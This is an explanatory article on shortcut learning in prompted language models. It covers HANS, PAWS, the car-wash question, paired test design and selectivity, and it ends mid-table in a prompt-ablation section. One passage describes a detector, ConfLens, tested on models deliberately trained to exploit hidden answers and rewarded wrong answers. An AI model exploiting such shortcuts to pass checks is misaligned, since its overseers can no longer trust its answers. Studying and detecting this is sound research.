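# Spurious correlations between tasks, labels and surface features in prompted language models

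## What the correlations are and how a shortcut works

A language model can answer a question correctly for a reason that has little to do with the question. During training, it may learn that a surface feature of the text tends to occur with a certain answer, and it may later answer from that feature alone. *Exploring and Mitigating Shortcut Learning for Generative Large Language Models* (Sun, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) guarantees the truth of another (the hypothesis). The premise is "The judges supported the manager and the lawyers", and the hypothesis is "The lawyers supported the manager". The correct answer is "non-entailment", because the premise can be true whether or not the lawyers supported the manager. Sun and colleagues list "entailment" as the wrong prediction.

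Every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. In most collections of inference items, this is a good sign of entailment, because the easy way to write a sentence that follows from another is to delete part of it. "The judges supported the manager" does follow from the premise, and all its words occur there too, so a rule that only checks for shared words would give both hypotheses the same label.

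Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict text from a huge general corpus. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) showed with GPT-3 that a large pretrained model can take on a task from its input text (the prompt) without any change to its weights. A model used this way is called a prompted model. The prompt may contain only an instruction, which is called the zero-shot case, or it may also include a few worked input–label examples, called demonstrations. Adapting to a task from demonstrations is called in-context learning. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma et al., 2021) introduced instruction tuning with the model FLAN. Instruction tuning fine-tunes a pretrained model on many datasets written as instructions with answers. It is one form of post-training, which covers all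 training after pretraining, including training on human preferences or rewards.

A label word is the word the model must output to name a class, such as "entailment", "Yes" or "positive". A task cue is anything in the prompt that reveals the kind of task, such as an instruction, a template, a question form or the set of label words. A surface feature is a property one can detect without understanding the input, such as shared words, a negation or a sentence pattern.

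### The correlation as a difference in probabilities

Write $t$ for the task, $f$ for the surface feature and $y$ for the label. Within the task, the feature carries information about the label when

$$P(y \mid f, t) \neq P(y \mid t).$$

Suppose a training mixture contains 1,000 inference items and 1,000 paraphrase items, where the paraphrase task asks whether two questions mean the same thing. The counts in this example are invented.

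| Task | Word overlap | "Entailment" or "duplicate" | Other label | Share with the first label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | high | 180 | 20 | 90% |
| Inference | low | 320 | 480 | 40% |
| Inference | all | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Paraphrase | high | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| Paraphrase | low | 240 | 560 | 30% |
| Paraphrase | all | 400 | 600 | 40% |

High overlap lifts the probability of "entailment" from 0.5 to 0.9 in the inference task, and that of "duplicate" from 0.4 to 0.8 in the paraphrase task. Now ignore the task. Of the 400 high-overlap items, 180 carry "entailment" and 160 carry "duplicate", so overlap alone hardly favours one label word over the other. The feature becomes a strong predictor only once something in the prompt has settled which task it is. This is a task–feature–label correlation: a learned association in which a surface feature predicts a label once the model has recognised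 a certain task. (If both tasks used "yes" and "no", overlap would point to "yes" in 340 of the 400 cases and the task would matter much less. The choice of label words is part of the phenomenon.)

A shortcut is a decision rule that uses such a correlation and fails where the correlation does not hold. Suppose a model answers every low-overlap item in the inference task correctly and answers "entailment" to every high-overlap item. It scores 98% on the 1,000 items and gets only the 20 conflict cases wrong, which are the items where the shortcut and the task give different answers. This failure is usually measured by the label gap, which is accuracy on items whose correct label the shortcut favours minus accuracy on the rest. The gap among the high-overlap items is 100 points.

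Researchers disagree about when an informative correlation is spurious. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strictest position. They argue that no single feature in a language-understanding task should make one label more likely than another, so every such correlation is spurious, even the one between "amazing" and a favourable film review. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, considers this too broad and adds a causal condition that the label must also stay the same when someone edits the feature. For example, if reviewers happen to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" predict praise in "the pizza was amazing". Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the review favourable, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does not, so only the correlation with "pizza" is spurious. On this view, a difference in label probabilities is necessary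 but not sufficient for a spurious correlation.

Word overlap is awkward for Eisenstein's condition, as Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, show. Take the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the doctor", which is entailed. Change "doctor" in the hypothesis to "guard" and the overlap drops, but so does the entailment. The label does depend on the shared words. Joshi and colleagues therefore separate two quantities:

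- the probability of necessity, which is the chance that the label changes if the feature is changed in an item that has both;
- the probability of sufficiency, which is the chance that adding the feature produces the label in an item that has neither.

A director's name in a film review is low on both necessity and sufficiency. Word overlap is high on necessity and low on sufficiency, and they define spuriousness as one minus sufficiency. They admit that this may be too strict, since context can modify the effect of almost any feature. Still, it is the most useful account for overlap because it identifies the fault as relying on shared words alone. A good model's answer should depend partly on which words the sentences share.

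Usage has not settled since. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) defines spurious correlations in terms of features that predict the answer in training but are not causally related to the task, while *UNMASK* (2026) looks for surface patterns that are "not logically necessary" for it. Overlap fits neither definition well. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed 65 papers in a first round of coding and found very few that relied on a causal definition. Researchers mostly judged a correlation by whether it was relevant to the task, whether it would generalise, whether a person would use it, or whether it did harm. Generalisation is the practical criterion for someone testing a prompted model, because they can try to write valid items for the same task that have the feature but a different correct label, then check whether the model fails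 on them.

### From annotation artefacts to multi-task models

Researchers first noticed the problem in the datasets. To build SNLI and MultiNLI (often MNLI), two large inference collections, crowd workers received a premise and wrote one hypothesis that had to be true, one that might be true and one that could not be true. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Inference is impossible without the premise, yet the classifier got 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI right, compared with about 35% for always guessing the most common label. It could do this because the workers wrote contradictions with "nobody" and "never", added purposes and causes to neutral hypotheses, and made many entailed hypotheses by cutting words from the premise. In SNLI, the premise contains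 every word of 8.8% of the entailed hypotheses and only 0.2% of the others. If the three labels are equally common, a hypothesis whose words all appear in the premise has about a 96% chance of being entailed.

Gururangan and colleagues named such patterns annotation artefacts. They also appear in other collections. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) reports that Poliak and colleagues found in 2018 that hypothesis-only models beat the majority guess on six of ten inference datasets. Gardner and colleagues model a worker who, with probability $r$, discards an item in which the feature occurs with the "wrong" one of two labels. The probability of the other label given the feature is then $1/(2-r)$, which is 0.5 for an unbiased worker ($r = 0$) and 0.67 at $r = 0.5$. This probability does not depend on the number of items, so collecting more data from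 the same workers does not help.

Finding an artefact in the data does not prove that a model uses it. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built a test set, HANS, to check whether models rely on word overlap. Among MNLI training items whose premise contains every word of the hypothesis, they counted 2,158 labelled entailment and 261 with another label, so a model that always predicts entailment from overlap is right on 89% of these items. HANS has 30,000 items made from templates, all with complete overlap, but only half are entailed. Some also meet narrower conditions, such as the hypothesis being an unbroken stretch of the premise (premise "The doctor near the actor danced", hypothesis "The actor danced"). Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, which was then one of the best, were nearly always right on the entailed items. On the others they mostly scored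 below 10%, while random guessing would score 50%.

*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) tests whether models rely on shared words to identify paraphrases. In a large set of question pairs from Quora, 80% of the roughly 1,000 pairs with identical words were paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues produced new pairs by swapping words ("Can a bad person become good?", "Can a good person become bad?") and, for text from Wikipedia, also by translating sentences into German and back, which tends to preserve the meaning. Human raters labelled the resulting 108,463 pairs. BERT trained on the Quora pairs scored over 90% on Quora but 33% on the PAWS pairs from the same source. Only 31% of those PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so answering "paraphrase" every time would score about the same. Adding 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data raised the PAWS score to 85%.

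Each of these models had learned one task from one dataset, so a correlation between a feature and a label was enough to describe what went wrong. Brown and colleagues attributed spurious correlations to training expressive models on narrow data. They listed avoiding these correlations as an advantage of zero-shot prompting, unless the correlations occurred very broadly in the pretraining text.

Instruction tuning brought the narrow datasets back into training. Wei and colleagues' mixture contained 62 of them, including SNLI, grouped into twelve clusters of tasks. Each dataset was rewritten with ten templates, and the classification prompts listed the permitted label words. Inference and paraphrase were separate clusters, but similar enough that the researchers dropped one from training whenever they tested on the other. A model trained on such a mixture is exposed to the old artefacts again,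 now with an instruction and a set of label words attached. Sun and colleagues found large label gaps in instruction-tuned models and hardly any in their untuned counterparts, so they rewrote the association as "task ↔ feature ↔ label".

The task matters because what a model learns in one task may mislead it in the next. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) warn in *A Unified Causal View of Instruction Tuning* that a feature's correlation with the label can change drastically in a new task. A feature can also be correlated with an action instead of a label word. *Spurious Tool Use* describes agents that learn to call a tool whenever a certain cue appears, whether or not the tool is needed.

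### Memory, meaning and inability

A model's training data may have included the test item itself. Brown and colleagues checked GPT-3 for this, since web text can contain whole test sets, and found little effect on most datasets but possible inflation on a few. Freshly written items can distinguish recall from a shortcut, because recall depends on the particular item and a shortcut depends on the feature. On an old public set like HANS, memorised correct answers could even hide a shortcut. When McCoy and colleagues added HANS-like examples to the training data, scores rose sharply, possibly because the models had memorised the templates. To check, they retrained the models with some templates withheld. BERT performed well on several of the withheld templates, but it seems to have replaced one shortcut with another. It scored 0% on entailed passive sentences, probably because the passives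 still in its training data included many that were not entailed.

Using the meaning of a label word is often legitimate. The word "positive" in a prompt suggests sentiment classification, and a person would draw the same conclusion. Task recognition means identifying a known task and its labels from the prompt, while task learning means working out the input–label mapping from the demonstrations. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) put random labels on the demonstrations and saw accuracy barely fall across 12 models, which suggests that much of the benefit had come from recognition. Recognition becomes a shortcut when it leads the model to an answer that the input does not support. To separate task learning from task recognition, experimenters use symbolic labels (arbitrary strings such as "A4" or "foo") or flipped labels (such as "negative" for favourable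 reviews). In *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, Song, Li and colleagues (2024) define shortcuts more broadly. They count reliance on a label's usual meaning among the "instinctive" shortcuts that a model brings to the prompt, as opposed to those it acquires from skewed demonstrations.

A model that errs because it cannot do the task should err about equally on both labels. LLaMA-7B, which has had no instruction tuning, got 57% of Sun and colleagues' HANS items right with demonstrations in the prompt, and its accuracy on the two labels differed by one point. Untrained human readers also found HANS hard, but they scored 75% on entailed items and 77% on the others, whereas the four models' scores were lopsided.

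A large gap is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it seems. The non-entailed HANS items use constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives and sentences opening with "probably", and a model may fail on them because they are unfamiliar. Joshi and colleagues compared HANS with ordinary MNLI items in which over 80% of the hypothesis's words also occur in the premise. For RoBERTa-large, the label gap was 44 points on HANS and 3.5 on the ordinary items, so the apparent strength of the shortcut depends heavily on the source of the conflict cases. McCoy and colleagues partly answer this objection for BERT. Earlier syntactic tests indicated that BERT could distinguish subjects from objects, yet it still got 0% on items that merely swapped them.

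All HANS items have high overlap, so a label preference (a tendency to output one label word regardless of the input) would produce the same gap as an overlap shortcut. BERT scores 84% on MNLI, which has three roughly equal classes, so a label preference can't explain its gap. A prompted model needs a separate check for label preference, using items with low overlap.

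## Building tests in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer

Testing whether a prompted model relies on a surface feature requires conflict cases. In HANS, these often use different constructions from the other items, which makes the label gap hard to interpret. A better test pairs each conflict case with a nearly identical item for which the shortcut gives the right answer. The hypotheses from the opening example, "The judges supported the manager" and "The lawyers supported the manager", differ in one word, but only the first follows from the premise.

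The procedure has five steps:

1. Name the suspected feature, precisely enough that a short program could detect it.
2. Write conflict cases for it, and check that each is a valid item for the task.
3. Give each conflict case a twin by making the smallest edit that changes the correct label and leaves the feature in place. People who have not seen the model's answers should confirm both labels.
4. Balance the rest. Twins make the labels equally common, but the order of the answer options also needs to vary. Some items should lack the feature, to catch a model that prefers one label word on every input.
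5. Score the twins together, so that a model gets full credit only if its answer changes with the edit.

### Finding a feature to test

Published lists are the easiest source of candidate shortcuts. For natural language inference, they include word overlap between the premise and hypothesis, negation in the hypothesis, and hypothesis length. Such lists exist only for tasks that researchers have studied closely.

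For other labelled datasets, one can count how often each word $w$ occurs with each label $y$. A common statistic is pointwise mutual information,

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,y)=\log\frac{P(w,y)}{P(w)\,P(y)},$$

which is positive when the word and the label occur together more often than they would by chance. It is quick to compute, but it looks at single words, so it misses a relation between two sentences, such as overlap. It also ranks "excellent" highly in film reviews, where the word is perfectly good evidence. And it describes only the dataset, whereas the question is about the model.

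*UNMASK* addresses all three problems by having one language model propose patterns and then testing whether another model uses them. GPT-4o reads batches of 40 examples without their labels and writes each pattern it notices as a line of Python that is true or false for any input. On MNLI this gave 625 candidates, of which 172 remained after the pipeline removed duplicates and repaired or discarded faulty code. The pipeline then checks whether each pattern occurs with a label more often than expected by chance, correcting for the number of tests, and repeats the check on held-out data. In both checks the pattern must multiply the odds of the label by at least 1.5. The pipeline selects the final ten patterns using a score that combines strength, coverage and precision.

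Two checks on the model follow. The first takes items that have the pattern but a different correct label, and asks whether the model predicts the pattern's label more often there than when the pattern is absent. For the second, GPT-4o rewrites items so that the pattern disappears and the correct label stays the same, and another model, Qwen3-32B, labels the result without being told the intended answer. If $x$ is the original, $x'$ the rewritten item and $y$ the label that goes with the pattern, the effect is

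$$\Delta p = p(y\mid x') - p(y\mid x).$$

A pattern counts as used if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant. (These edits remove the feature and keep the answer, while the twins above keep the feature and change the answer.)

Nine of the ten MNLI patterns passed for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Removing any of three versions of word overlap lowered the probability of "entailment" by 11 to 15 points, and removing negation from the hypothesis lowered the probability of "contradiction" by 8 points. In film reviews, the pipeline found words such as "superb" that multiplied the odds of a label by about five. None of these words passed, because rewriting a review without them barely changed BERT's prediction. Word–label statistics alone would have flagged all of these words. In online comments labelled for toxicity, the top ten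 words by mutual information were all insults. *UNMASK* found patterns covering six of the eight demographic identities marked by the dataset's annotators, without using their annotations.

The patterns can also guide retraining. On the non-entailed HANS items built to test plain word overlap, the best retraining method raised BERT's accuracy from 9.5% to 55.5% and RoBERTa's from 80.5% to 90.2%. BERT's new score is only slightly better than guessing, and it varied widely across three training runs. On items whose hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, BERT reached only 19% even after retraining.

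Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The instructions to GPT-4o mention word overlap as an example of something a pattern may check, so its rediscovery of overlap was hardly independent. Rewriting a hypothesis to share fewer words with the premise may also make the entailment harder to see, which could explain part of the 15-point fall. The one pattern that failed on both models, "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, had the highest odds ratio. *UNMASK* presents this as proof that a strong correlation need not influence a model. But removing the pattern lowered the probability by 7.4 points, almost as much as removing negation did, and the significance test it failed had only 27 usable pairs, so it is safer to treat the pattern's influence as unknown.

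BERT and RoBERTa are fine-tuned classifiers with known training data. For a prompted model, the tester rarely knows which datasets it was trained on, so correlations in a public dataset can only suggest what to test. The edit-and-compare step is still easy to apply, since it needs only the probability of a label word before and after the edit, or how often the model outputs that word over repeated samples.

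### What a single accuracy figure hides

Let $a_f$ be accuracy on items whose correct label the shortcut favours, and $a_c$ accuracy on the conflict cases. On a balanced set, overall accuracy $a$ and the label gap $G$ are

$$a=\frac{a_f+a_c}{2},\qquad G=a_f-a_c,$$

which gives $a_f=a+G/2$ and $a_c=a-G/2$. An accuracy of 72.6% looks respectable on a task with two labels. With a label gap of 54.8 points, it means that the model gets 72.6 + 27.4 = 100% on one label and 72.6 − 27.4 = 45.2% on the other, where a coin toss would do better. Unbalanced data hide even more. If 89% of the items were entailed, as among the MNLI training items with complete overlap, the same model would score 94%.

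The label gap isn't enough either, because it is zero both for a perfect model and for one that guesses at random. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, use a measure that separates the two. Choose one of the two possible answers. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the model gives it when it is right, and $p_R$ the probability that the model still gives it after a small edit has made it wrong. Selectivity and balanced accuracy are then

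$$S=p_A-p_R,\qquad \text{balanced accuracy}=\frac{p_A+(1-p_R)}{2}=\frac{1+S}{2}.$$

A perfect model has $S=1$. A model that guesses, or always gives the same answer, has $S=0$. The model with 72.6% accuracy outputs "entailment" for all the entailed items and 54.8% of the others, so its selectivity is 0.452. Both measures are worth reporting because the gap shows the direction of the errors and selectivity shows how closely the answers follow the task.

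If a model always answers the same prompt in the same way, selectivity is the share of pairs with both answers right minus the share with both wrong. Pairs on which the model gives the chosen answer twice add equally to $p_A$ and $p_R$, so they cancel out.

### The car-wash question

Li and colleagues started from a question that spread on social media in February 2026. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. They should drive, because the car has to be there. Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, run by a company that provides access to many models, found that 42 of them answered "walk" on a single try. The words "walk or drive" indicate the kind of task, the short distance is the surface feature, and "walk" is the answer that usually goes with a short distance. Similar tests alter a riddle so that its well-known answer becomes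 wrong.

A model that answers "drive" may have taken the car into account, or it may just favour driving. We can't tell which from this question alone. In the twin question, the trip to the car wash is to buy a gift card, so walking is the sensible choice. Li and colleagues call the original, in which a hidden constraint applies, the active version, and the twin the removed version. $p_A$ and $p_R$ are the probabilities, in the active and removed versions, of the action that the constraint would require, here driving.

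**Distance sweeps.** Their most detailed experiment used seven models with downloadable weights, from the Qwen and GPT-OSS families, with 4 to 120 billion parameters. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and computed

$$s=\log p(\text{walk})-\log p(\text{drive}),$$

which is positive when the model favours walking. As a control, they did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where distance really should decide. A model that grasped the constraint would stay on the "drive" side for the car wash at every distance, and its curve would be flat.

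None of the curves was flat. At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B had a score of 8.4 for coffee and 4.9 for the car wash, so the constraint had some effect, but the odds for the car wash still favoured walking by over 100 to 1. The model began to favour driving there at 2 kilometres. Six of the seven models favoured walking to the car wash at short range and switched between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving throughout, but it also only slightly favoured walking to a coffee shop 10 metres away ($s=0.9$). Li and colleagues conclude that the constraint shifts the curve by a roughly constant amount instead of determining the answer, and that GPT-OSS-120B was right because its curve started low.

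The switch is convincing evidence, because the car has to be at the car wash whether it is 50 metres away or 3 kilometres. The evidence for a constant shift is weaker. Li and colleagues report correlations of at least 0.80 between the two curves, but any two falling curves correlate. For Qwen3-8B, the difference between the curves was 8.8 at 10 metres but 4.9 on average. They also read off the probabilities immediately after the question, so the models had no chance to reason first. The answer key is doubtful for one of their two further scenarios, which is about how to get to a tyre shop with a flat tyre. Li and colleagues count driving as correct, although their own list of constraints gives driving on a flat tyre as an example of a violation.

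HOB, the Heuristic Override Benchmark, covers a wider range of everyday advice with 500 prompts. In its 142 active scenarios, one option looks right because it is nearby, quick, cheap or suitably named, but an unstated requirement rules it out. The other prompts include 141 rewrites without that requirement and variants in which the cue favoring the option is stronger or weaker. Fourteen models wrote free answers, which another model graded. On average, they got 84.2% of the active scenarios right, but only 61.5% of those in which something had to be physically present at the destination, as with the car wash. GPT-OSS-120B, the model that had answered the car-wash question correctly, came last overall with 70.6% and scored 32% on these presence items.

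Varying the strength of the cue is a useful check in any such test. On 19 scenarios with three versions each, accuracy rose from 70.0% with a strong cue to 76.1% and then 84.3% as the cue weakened, which would be hard to explain if the models lacked the relevant knowledge. Eleven of the 14 models did worse on the rewrites without the constraint than on the scenarios with it. This suggests that the models tend to choose the cautious option, but the rewrites differed from the originals by ten words on average, and only 4 of the 100 rewrites that Li and colleagues audited qualified as minimal edits.

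CORE-100 contains 100 human-validated pairs of scenarios, and the two versions in a pair differ by a median of two word-level changes. In one pair, replacing "couch" with "lamp" changes which action is better, because a person can carry a lamp. Five people judged each version. A scenario was kept only if at least four agreed on the better action and two auditors confirmed that nothing else had changed. Of 141 candidates, 100 met these criteria, and the researchers fixed each batch before running any model on it. Ten models then chose between two labelled options, seven times per prompt.

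| Model | $p_A$ | $p_R$ | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy | $p_A$, presence items only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
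| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.93 | – |

For GPT-5.4, $S=0.92-0.31=0.61$ and balanced accuracy is $(1+0.61)/2=0.805$. For Claude Opus 4.6, $S=1.00-0.18=0.82$ and balanced accuracy is 0.91. A test containing only active items would give them 92% and 100%. In general, such a test overstates balanced accuracy by

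$$p_A-\frac{1+S}{2}=\frac{p_R-(1-p_A)}{2},$$

which is half the difference between two error rates: applying the constraint when it is absent, and missing it when it is present. All ten models made the first error more often, so scoring only the active items flattered every one of them. It also put Claude Opus 4.6 first, while paired scoring puts it fourth. The order at the top is not settled, however. With 100 pairs, the 95% interval for its selectivity runs from 0.74 to 0.89, and that of the leader, DeepSeek V4 Pro, from 0.82 to 0.92.

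A misleading short distance does not fully explain these results. The suspected shortcut favours the tempting option, so GPT-5.4's label gap is 0.69 − 0.92 = −0.23. Over all 100 pairs, the model made more errors by ignoring the cue than by following it. A single average over those pairs would have hidden the car-wash error, which persists on the presence items. GPT-5.4 chose the required action on only 47% of these items and Llama 4 Scout on 28%, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no such errors.

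Balanced accuracy also treats the two errors as equally bad. This is right for diagnosing a shortcut but wrong for judging advice, because someone who walks to the car wash can't wash the car, while someone who drives 50 metres to buy a gift card only wastes a little fuel.

The human reference is inflated, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, because they used the same ratings to select the scenarios. The raters could also answer "both", "depends" or "neither", while the models had to pick one option.

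Grading needs as much care as writing the items, and a grader should never see what a pair is meant to test. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the scenario's constraint and asked it to grade other models' answers, it marked as wrong 95 of 96 correct answers to the versions with the constraint removed. When they gave it only the question, the correct answer and the response, it agreed with a simple program on all 480 sampled answers.

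### Prompts that appear to fix the problem

A prompt that makes a model more cautious everywhere will raise its score on any test containing only active items. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the car-wash question from 0% to 85% with instructions to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Sonnet 4.6 scored 100% with the same instructions alone, but 0% and 30% when they were placed inside two longer prompts of the kind companies use in products. With the short prompt, every answer also mentioned that the car had to be there, which makes it less likely that the model simply preferred driving regardless of the question. But neither experiment included a twin, so we can't tell whether the instructions would also have produced "drive" for the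 gift card.

Li and colleagues ran that check on CORE-100 for three prompts and four models. The prompts asked the model to think step by step, to list the conditions that the goal requires, or to break the goal into steps. Only one of the twelve combinations improved selectivity after correction for multiple tests. Breaking the goal into steps raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.04. Six estimates were negative. Listing conditions left GPT-5.4 almost unchanged on the active versions, but made it apply absent constraints more often and lowered its selectivity by 0.04. A fourth prompt asked the model to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable. Li and colleagues kept it out of the main analysis because it reveals the contrast being tested. It lowered DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53, although the model's accuracy on the active versions hardly changed.

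Listing conditions had appeared to help on HOB. The share of prompts that GPT-5.4 got right in all ten samples rose from 65.8% to 74.8%, and Llama 4 Scout's rose from 51.2% to 57.8%. Llama 4 Scout's total was misleading, because its score on the active scenarios fell by ten points while its score on the rewrites doubled. But GPT-5.4 improved by more than ten points on both, and a general push towards caution would not do that. The two benchmarks use different pairs, answer formats and scoring, so the prompt may help when the model writes a free answer. The negative result covers only one wording of each prompt, with the model choosing between fixed answers.

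### Free answers and newer models

All these measurements concern behaviour. High selectivity means that the answer changes when the constraint does, but it does not show how the model computes the answer. The forced choice also prevents the model from responding as a person might well do, such as by pointing out the problem and asking what the user wants.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested free-form answers from models including the newer Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Its benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 requests that cannot succeed, such as refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station, with numbers added to invite a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 identified the problem and declined to go along with the request in 54.8% of cases, compared with 44.5% for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5%, compared with 41.2% for GPT-5.4. In another 21.7% of cases,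 GPT-5.5 recognised the problem but carried on regardless, an error that a forced-choice test cannot reveal.

The low scores are weak evidence of how often such errors occur in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues rewrote prompts until a strong model failed on them and kept only those prompts. Testers can't compute selectivity from SaliTrap because every request in it is impossible, so a model that objected to everything would do well. SaliTrap shows that the problem outlasted one model generation, but stronger models have appeared since both studies, so a tester should run the pairs again instead of relying on published scores.

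### When no twin can be written

Sometimes nobody knows which feature the shortcut relies on, or no small edit will change the correct answer. In these cases, if the model writes out its reasoning, researchers can check when it settles on an answer. A model that works the problem out should become confident gradually, while one that uses a shortcut may be confident from the start and spend the rest of the text justifying its answer.

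Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, turned this idea into a detector called ConfLens. It cuts the reasoning into steps, and after each step it inserts markers that end the reasoning and open the answer. It then reads the model's probabilities $p_k(i)$ for every possible next token $i$ (a word or piece of a word) after step $k$ and computes

$$C_k=\sum_i p_k(i)\log p_k(i).$$

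$C_k$ is the negative of the entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. It is zero when all the probability falls on one token and becomes more negative as the probability spreads out. For two tokens, it is −0.69 when the probability is split equally and −0.06 when the split is 99% to 1%. ConfLens plots these values over the course of the reasoning and takes the area under the curve. A large area means early commitment, and ConfLens reaches its verdict by comparing the area with a threshold chosen on validation data. The method does not require the correct answer, but it does require the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide in full.

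To test their method for detecting shortcuts, Zhang and colleagues planted shortcuts in maths and code problems. In one setting, the prompt included a claim that a Stanford professor had given the correct answer. In another, they trained the model on problems with the answer hidden in them, for example as the question number. In the third, training rewarded certain wrong answers, such as any number divisible by 5. They tested three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters. They measured how often a randomly chosen shortcut response scored higher than a randomly chosen honest one, which would be 50% by guessing. The result was 78% to 95% for maths and 64% to 77% for code. GPT-4o, which judged responses by their written reasoning, did worse in most settings. An earlier method that samples eight answers at each step was about as good on maths but took over ten times as long.

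A model may also be confident early because the question is easy. Zhang and colleagues kept only hard maths problems, so their figures don't measure how often the detector would wrongly flag a model that knew the answer. In the two settings with hints, they also needed paired comparisons to identify shortcuts, counting a response as one if the model was right with the hint and wrong without it. To set a threshold for a new task, someone applying the detector would need at least some cases in which the shortcut is already known. In a task such as inference, a prompted model may output only a label word, which leaves no reasoning trajectory to examine.

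## Removing the task description and the label words from the prompt

After conflict cases expose a shortcut, testers can look for the part of the prompt that triggers it. Sun and colleagues did this by ablation, removing an element to see what changed. Of the three elements in a task–feature–label correlation, the feature has to stay because it belongs to the test item, and a HANS item without shared words would no longer be a conflict case. A tester can remove the task cue by deleting the task description, remove the label words by replacing "Yes" and "No" with symbolic labels, or do both. If the label gap closes, what was removed was probably helping to trigger the shortcut.

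### Models with and without post-training

Sun and colleagues first needed models that did better on entailed HANS items than on non-entailed ones, so that there was a gap to close. They tested three post-trained models and untuned models of similar size on 1,000 items, half of them entailed. Each model answered without demonstrations, if it could, and then with 16 demonstrations drawn from other HANS items. They gave no figure for the gap when a model did at least as well on the non-entailed items, and the tables below mark these cases "≤ 0".

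| Model | Accuracy, no demonstrations | Label gap | Accuracy, 16 demonstrations | Label gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B (untuned) | – | – | 56.7% | 1.0 |
| Alpaca-7B | 51.3% | 32.5 | 49.6% | 40.1 |
| T5-XXL (untuned) | 69.5% | ≤ 0 | 50.0% | ≤ 0 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 72.6% | 54.8 | 75.3% | 49.3 |
| GPT-3 davinci (untuned) | – | – | 63.0% | ≤ 0 |
| ChatGPT | 72.2% | 26.3 | 75.4% | 15.9 |

All three post-trained models have a large gap, and none of the untuned ones does. The gaps appear even without demonstrations, so the models can't have picked up the shortcut from the prompt. Sun and colleagues attribute the shortcut to instruction tuning or to training on human preferences.

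The three gaps don't all mean the same thing. ChatGPT without demonstrations got about 85% of the entailed items and 59% of the others right. Alpaca got about 68% and 35% right, so it answered "entailment" almost as often on the non-entailed items (65%) as on the entailed ones. Its selectivity is 0.03, compared with 0.44 for ChatGPT and 0.45 for Flan-T5. Alpaca's gap looks more like a label preference than a shortcut that sometimes overrides the task, because its answers hardly depended on the item.

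### Four versions of the prompt

The ablation itself used only ChatGPT, which had the smallest gap of the three post-trained models. Crossing the two removable elements gives four prompts:

| Prompt | Form of each demonstration |
|---|---|
| Instruction with Yes/No | ⟨hypothesis⟩ ⟨premise⟩ Do these sentences show entailment? The answer is Yes |
| Yes/No alone | Sentence 1: ⟨premise⟩ Sentence 2: ⟨hypothesis⟩ Label: Yes |
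| Symbols alone | Sentence 1: ⟨premise⟩ Sentence 2: ⟨hypothesis⟩ Label: A4 |
| Instruction with symbols | ⟨hypothesis⟩ ⟨premise⟩ Do these sentences show entailment? The answer is A4 |

"A4" stands for entailment and "B6" for non-entailment. With symbols alone, the prompt doesn't name the task, so the model has to infer it from the demonstrations. The next table gives accuracy in per cent, with the label gap in brackets.

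| Prompt | 4 demonstrations | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction with Yes/No | 72.4 (20.3) | 72.9 (23.3) | 72.4 (23.1) | 72.7 (26.7) | 76.2 (24.8) |
| Yes/No alone | 70.0 (18.8) | 68.1 (29.4) | 71.0 (28.8) | 74.7 (15.0) | 77.0 (2.4) |
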